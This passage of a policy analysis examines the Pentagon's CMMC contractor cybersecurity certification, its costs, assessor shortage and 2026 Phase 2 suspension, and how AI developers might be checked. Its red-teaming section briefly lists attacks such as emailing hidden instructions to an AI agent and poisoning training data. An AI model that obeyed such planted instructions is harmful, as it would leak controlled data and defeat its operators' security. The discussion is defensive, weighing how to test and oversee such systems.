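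An outside assessor would have caught the missing plans almost at once, since nobody can complete a CMMC assessment without such a plan. The lawsuit was not settled until two years after the alleged conduct ended and almost nine years after it began.

A rough calculation shows how often the government would have to catch offenders for the threat to work. Suppose a company saves $388,600 by not complying, which is the Small Business Administration's estimate of the cost for a small self-assessed firm, and pays $4.6 million if caught:

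388,600 ÷ 4,600,000 ≈ 0.084

On those figures, cheating is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above about 8 per cent. With a $13 million penalty, the threshold falls to 3 per cent. Real companies also worry about their reputation and future contracts, which lowers it further. But the Act covers only knowing falsehoods, which include those told with reckless disregard for the truth but not ordinary mistakes. A company that sincerely misunderstood a requirement has little to fear from the Act, even though its network is as exposed as a cheater's.

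The suspension has made these cases more important. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026), a paper from a North Carolina centre that supports defence businesses, notes that the programme's enforcement now depends more on accurate self-assessments.

### What an outside check adds

A private assessor has less reason than the company to overlook a gap, and has usually seen many other networks. It must also pass a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC before it can certify companies. But the company chooses the assessor and pays the fee, and an assessor known for strictness may lose customers. There is little evidence on how often third-party certificates are wrong. The Pentagon could test this too, by sending DIBCAC to recheck a sample of certified companies.

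Government assessors don't earn their income from the companies they assess, so their results are probably the most trustworthy. But there are too few of these assessors to visit the whole industry.

CMMC is too new for anyone to know whether certification reduces breaches. The nearest comparison is Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies five basic kinds of control, such as firewalls and security updates. The government says organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims.

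That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for CMMC. Certification was voluntary rather than randomly assigned, so the certified organisations may already have been more careful than the others. Insurance claims mostly record losses that the victim noticed, such as ransomware, while a foreign intelligence service copying drawings tries to avoid detection. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the controls from the benefit of having someone check them. The benefit of checking is the central question for CMMC, because the controls are compulsory whether or not an outsider checks them.

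### The shortage of assessors

GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. Another 14 had passed their government assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 could lead a team.

If 80,000 companies each needed a certificate every three years, the assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year:

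26,700 ÷ 92 firms ≈ 290 assessments per firm per year

26,700 ÷ 290 lead assessors ≈ 92 assessments per lead per year

A lead assessor would have to complete nearly two company assessments a week, without holidays. The demand would have arrived gradually, because Phase 2 would have applied to contracts as they came up for award. Still, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors, instead of around 100, to cut waiting times and fees.

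GAO found that the Pentagon had not assessed or documented how it would cope with a shortage. Officials said such factors were outside the department's control and that senior leaders could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't fix the underlying problem and that frequent use could defeat the programme's purpose. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document these risks and plan for them.

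The Pentagon's own buyers were also unprepared. CMMC's managers wanted 70 per cent of the relevant staff to take each new training course within a year of the programme's start. For the introductory course, that meant about 113,000 people, but only 267 had finished it by September 2025.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of CMMC's cost differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because they count different things. GAO reports the Pentagon's range as $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. The more detailed figures in the table come from the Pentagon's 2024 programme rule. The Small Business Administration's figures come from MeriTalk's report that the Pentagon cited them when it suspended Phase 2. The price quoted to SmartCert, a five-person company, comes from MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The last row is from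 PreVeil, a security vendor.

| Source | Company and type of check | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Small, Level 2 self-assessment | $37,196 | Assessment and affirmations over three years |
| Pentagon | Small, Level 2 third-party | $104,670 | The same |
| Pentagon | Larger, Level 2 third-party | $117,768 | The same |
| Small Business Administration | Small, self-assessment | About $388,600 | Compliance |
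| Small Business Administration | Small, third-party | $593,800 | Compliance, per certification |
| SmartCert's quote | Five employees, third-party | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, assessor and repairs |
| PreVeil | Third-party | $30,000–50,000 | The assessment alone |

The Pentagon left the cost of implementing the 110 requirements out of its estimate because contractors already had to meet them under clause 252.204-7012. That is legally correct, but it makes the estimate far too low for a company that signed the clause years ago and did little to comply.

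The Small Business Administration's estimate for self-assessed firms is about ten times the Pentagon's. No outside assessor is involved, so most of that money must go on security measures, staff time and paperwork. The gap between its two figures is the most that third-party certification could add:

593,800 − 388,600 = 205,200, or about 35 per cent of the total

Even on the figures the Pentagon used to justify the suspension, dropping the outside check saves a small company about a third of the cost. The company must still pay the rest because it still has to protect CUI.

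The true saving is probably smaller for many firms. SmartCert's entire quote was slightly less than the $205,200 difference, and PreVeil's figure for the assessment is at most a quarter of that difference. PreVeil says consultants used to charge $40,000 to $70,000 for the documentation and that its own AI software does the work for $3,500 a year. PreVeil has an interest in that comparison because it sells the software, but a large fall in the cost of paperwork is plausible.

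Totals for the whole industry need even more care. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the cost of compliance for small businesses at over $7 billion. GAO says small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defence industry, which would be 60,000 of the 80,000 companies. At $593,800 each, they would spend about $36 billion, so the lower total must cover fewer companies, a shorter period or a cheaper mix of assessments.

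The burden also depends heavily on how much of a company's network is in scope. *Organized CMMC RFI Responses* (Waldron, 2026) collects comments from commercial contractors. One healthcare contractor said that CUI and patient records run through the same active systems, and that building a separate set would add delays and put patients at risk. An AI developer that trains commercial and defence models on one cluster would have a milder version of this problem.

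Contractors can pass some of their compliance costs on to the government, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). But a small company has to pay these costs before it knows whether it will win the contract, and a bidder with more contracts can spread the same costs across all of them.

### The suspension and the review

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended Phase 2, which was due to start on 10 November. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives their reasons. Davies cited "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and said there were too few assessors to do the work in time. Duffey said the pause would keep companies in the defence industry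 that would otherwise have to leave.

Two memos put the change into effect. They placed all of CMMC's future milestones "in abeyance until further notice", as National Law Review explains. Contracting officers had to amend any open solicitation that required third-party certification or Level 3, and remove the requirement from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification.

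The Pentagon also set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days, and asked the public for comments by 14 August. It asked about the burden of compliance and, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), how it could better recognise the commercial security products that companies already use. It also wanted views on making better use of self-attestation, according to a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026).

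On 3 September, before the review had finished, the Pentagon's procurement policy chief, John Tenaglia, issued a binding instruction for contracting officers to remove third-party assessment from active solicitations and existing contracts but keep the underlying security duties. This made the pause, first announced by memo, part of the contracting rules.

Six days later, Davies told a conference in Washington that the department had received more than 1,100 submissions, running to over 10,000 pages, and that more than 3,000 people had attended its meetings around the country. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes Davies as saying that people, not AI, were reading all the submissions. The review period ended on 11 September, but Secureframe (2026) reported that the task force still planned to spend three days away from the office before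 assembling its recommendations.

By late October, the task force had outlined its first steps. According to testimony in Congress, its most promising way to spare companies these costs is clearer CUI marking. That would narrow the scope of CMMC, but it wouldn't settle who should check the companies still covered.

Phase 2 did not begin on 10 November 2026. Going into December, the programme was still in the state that the Department of War's *About CMMC* describes. It was paused in Phase 1 and could require only self-assessments, at Levels 1 and 2, while the Pentagon carried out selected government-led assessments.

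Many companies are still pursuing certification despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey by the assessment firm Redspin in which 78.2 per cent of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, and 21.9 per cent had delayed or slowed down. One reason is that large contractors can demand a certificate from their suppliers whatever the Pentagon does. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were relaxing their requirements, and 39.5 per cent hadn't decided. Companies that answer an assessor's survey probably care more about CMMC than most, so the true share still pursuing certification may be lower.

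### Whether independent checks are worth keeping

Davies's main criticism of CMMC at the conference was that "compliance doesn't equal security," because a certificate describes a company on one day and attackers keep changing their methods. Davies also said that CMMC focused entirely on data and didn't help a manufacturer keep its production line running during an attack.

Both criticisms are fair, but they don't support the present arrangement. A self-assessment also checks compliance at one point in time against the same 110 requirements, and the company doing it has a stake in the result. Replacing certificates with self-assessments every three years therefore makes the evidence less reliable and no more recent.

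Davies said that more than half of the respondents favoured pausing the programme and reforming it to some degree. Those respondents did not necessarily oppose outside checks, since someone who wanted cheaper or better ones could have given the same answer.

Most of the organisations that defend independent checks earn money from them. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, calls its market-based system "the converse of bureaucracy" but accepts that documentation is duplicated and assessors interpret the rules inconsistently. Redspin welcomed the pause in *Reforming CMMC RFI* and asked the Pentagon to cut paperwork and reward proof that controls work, but keep some independent verification.

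MITRE (2024), the research organisation behind the ATLAS catalogue of AI attacks, is a more persuasive source because it doesn't sell CMMC certificates and has itself been through assessments by several government bodies. Commenting on the draft rule, it called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors comply with clause 252.204-7012. Many contractors also see benefits in certification. In Redspin's survey, three-quarters of respondents saw value in Level 2 beyond winning contracts, and 68.8 per cent of those, or about half of all respondents, mentioned independent validation.

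PreVeil proposes a compromise in which larger companies would keep third-party certification, while small ones would assess themselves, store evidence that the government could audit, and face real penalties for false statements. The calculation about lawsuits gives a rough idea of how many audits this would take. To give each of 80,000 companies an 8.4 per cent chance of a government check over three years, assessors would have to visit about 2,250 a year, or one-twelfth of the number that universal certification would need. That seems a better use of scarce assessors than certifying everyone or checking almost no one, provided the Pentagon chooses most of the companies at random and punishes serious offenders.

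### Why AI is harder to check

CMMC's timetable suits systems that change slowly. If a company deploys a new version of a model every week, it will release about 156 versions during a certificate's three-year term, and an assessor will have seen only one of them. The company's annual affirmations formally cover the other versions, but the senior official who makes them may not know whether last month's change to the training code removed a check on the data.

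The certificate would still have value after a model is retrained, because many controls, such as door locks, staff vetting and two-person approval, wouldn't need to be checked again. An AI module could therefore require periodic visits for these stable controls and some other kind of evidence for those that a new model or pipeline can break.

Assessors' expertise is a bigger obstacle. A lead assessor needs at least five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, plus an approved qualification. GAO doesn't mention machine learning in its account of these rules. A good network assessor could verify that a training cluster uses multi-factor login, but might not know whether a company's tests for backdoors work, or that clearing a GPU's main memory doesn't clear its registers.

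Training new assessors will also take time. Officials from The Cyber AB and the body that certifies assessors told GAO that they might need up to a year to update courses and exams once new rules are final. That estimate was for a new edition of a familiar standard, and teaching a new subject would presumably take longer. Many people who know both security and machine learning can also earn more at an AI company than as assessors.

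The costs weigh much more heavily on small companies than on large ones. SmartCert's cost of just under $200,000 is almost $40,000 per employee. For a leading developer, even the full $593,800 would be less than 1 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, a 2023 model.

Controls strong enough for a leading developer will cost much more than the assessment. In its programme rule, the Pentagon estimated that a larger company would spend $21.1 million implementing Level 3's extra requirements and another $4.1 million a year running them. Level 3 still falls well short of what RAND recommends against state hackers. A large AI company can afford these sums and will probably worry more about delays to its research. A 60-person manufacturer that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can't afford them, so applying the same checks to both would either drive out the manufacturer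 or be too lax for the developer.

### Continuous monitoring

Davies wants security checks to be continuous, and some AI controls suit this well. A company's systems could automatically report:

- how much data leaves the machines that store model weights;
- whether each training job checked its dataset against the approved fingerprint;
- how many copies of the weights exist and who opened them;
- whether memory isolation is switched on for every accelerator.

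These reports would show a problem within hours, whereas a visit every three years might miss it. FedRAMP already asks cloud providers on its 20x route for evidence in near real time, so hosts of certified AI services would have some of the equipment in place.

The weakness is that the company controls the machines that produce the reports. An intruder who takes over the network, or an employee who wants to hide a mistake, could send false reports. An outside assessor therefore still has to check the reporting system, though this is a narrower job than a full assessment. The reports also can't show whether managers take warnings about a colleague seriously. A central collection of live data on every developer's defences would be extremely useful to a spy, so the Pentagon should probably collect summaries and leave the details with each company.

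The NSA already offers contractors some free continuous services. One scans the parts of a company's network that face the internet, and had more than 1,300 users in August 2025. Another automatically looks for weaknesses by imitating a hacker inside the network, and had more than 500. GAO says such services can help a company partly meet some of CMMC's requirements. They would be a cheap starting point for small AI contractors, but the second service would need to reach far more of the 80,000 companies to replace other checks.

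### Government assessment of the leading developers

The shortage of assessors matters much less at the highest tier, because only eight companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks in May 2026. If a team of ten spent six weeks a year at each company, the assessments would take 480 person-weeks, or about ten people working full-time. The government could hire or borrow that many specialists, even at high salaries.

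DIBCAC is the natural choice for the work because it already performs Level 3 assessments. It would need machine-learning expertise, perhaps from the NSA, given its role under the June executive order. Government assessors can also hold security clearances and use classified intelligence about how foreign states attack AI companies. A private firm that inspected all eight would learn the weak points of each and become an attractive target.

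Annual visits still leave long gaps, so the team could also return when a developer opens a new data centre or trains a much more capable model, and rely on continuous reports between visits.

Keeping assessors independent is difficult because the Pentagon is a customer that badly wants these models and puts speed first. If assessors fail a supplier whose model thousands of staff use every day, officials will be under pressure to overrule them, and the power to issue waivers makes that easy. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might also fear that an assessment would be used to punish it. Having assessors report to someone outside the buying office and disclosing waivers to the armed services committees would reduce both risks.

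### Testing by attack

A red team can show whether the controls work together, which a checklist can't. It could try to steal a dummy file the size of the real weights, slip false records into a copy of a training set, or email hidden instructions to an agent that has access to fake controlled drawings. The results are easy to understand because they show whether each attack succeeded and how long the company took to notice.

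AI has made this kind of testing cheaper, and the suspension has revived the idea that automated attacks could replace assessments. McGraw opposes this idea in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance*. The objection is sound, because a test covers only the routes the attacker tries. It provides little evidence of whether the company screens its staff, wipes old disks or would report a theft.

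A clean result also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a red team makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be almost 3 per cent, because with that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

That figure applies only to attackers as good as the testers. Stronger ones may do much better, as they did in Kurakin and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments. And if the developer can choose a lenient tester, the result is no better than a self-assessment. A contract should therefore specify who does the testing, how much time and access they get, and how soon they must repeat it after a major change.

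### Matching the check to the company

| Company | Main check | How often | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm that fine-tunes a model on CUI | Self-assessment with stored evidence, and random government visits | Every three years, with scans in between | Most firms never get a visit |
| Host of a model for defence users | Outside assessment and automatic reports | Continuous, with a periodic visit | False or incomplete reports |
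| Developer of a leading model | Government team and an independent red team | Yearly, and after major changes | Pressure to pass an important supplier |

Shared facilities could greatly reduce the cost in the first row. At the House hearing in November, Lyndon Lattie, SmartCert's chief executive, and Dave Dimlich, who runs an IT reseller, proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive information without building their own systems. GAO describes two Pentagon efforts to try this: a pilot called Valion Cloud, which had 75 participants in July 2025, and an Army project to create a marketplace of secure environments for small companies.

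Neither seems designed for training models, but the Pentagon could add rented accelerators with controls already set up to clear memory between projects, log every job and check each dataset. A small contractor would then have to prove only what it does itself, such as training its staff and deciding who gets an account. Assessors with machine-learning skills could inspect one shared cluster instead of hundreds of small ones. Because the cluster would hold many companies' CUI and models, it would need stronger protection than any one of its users could afford.
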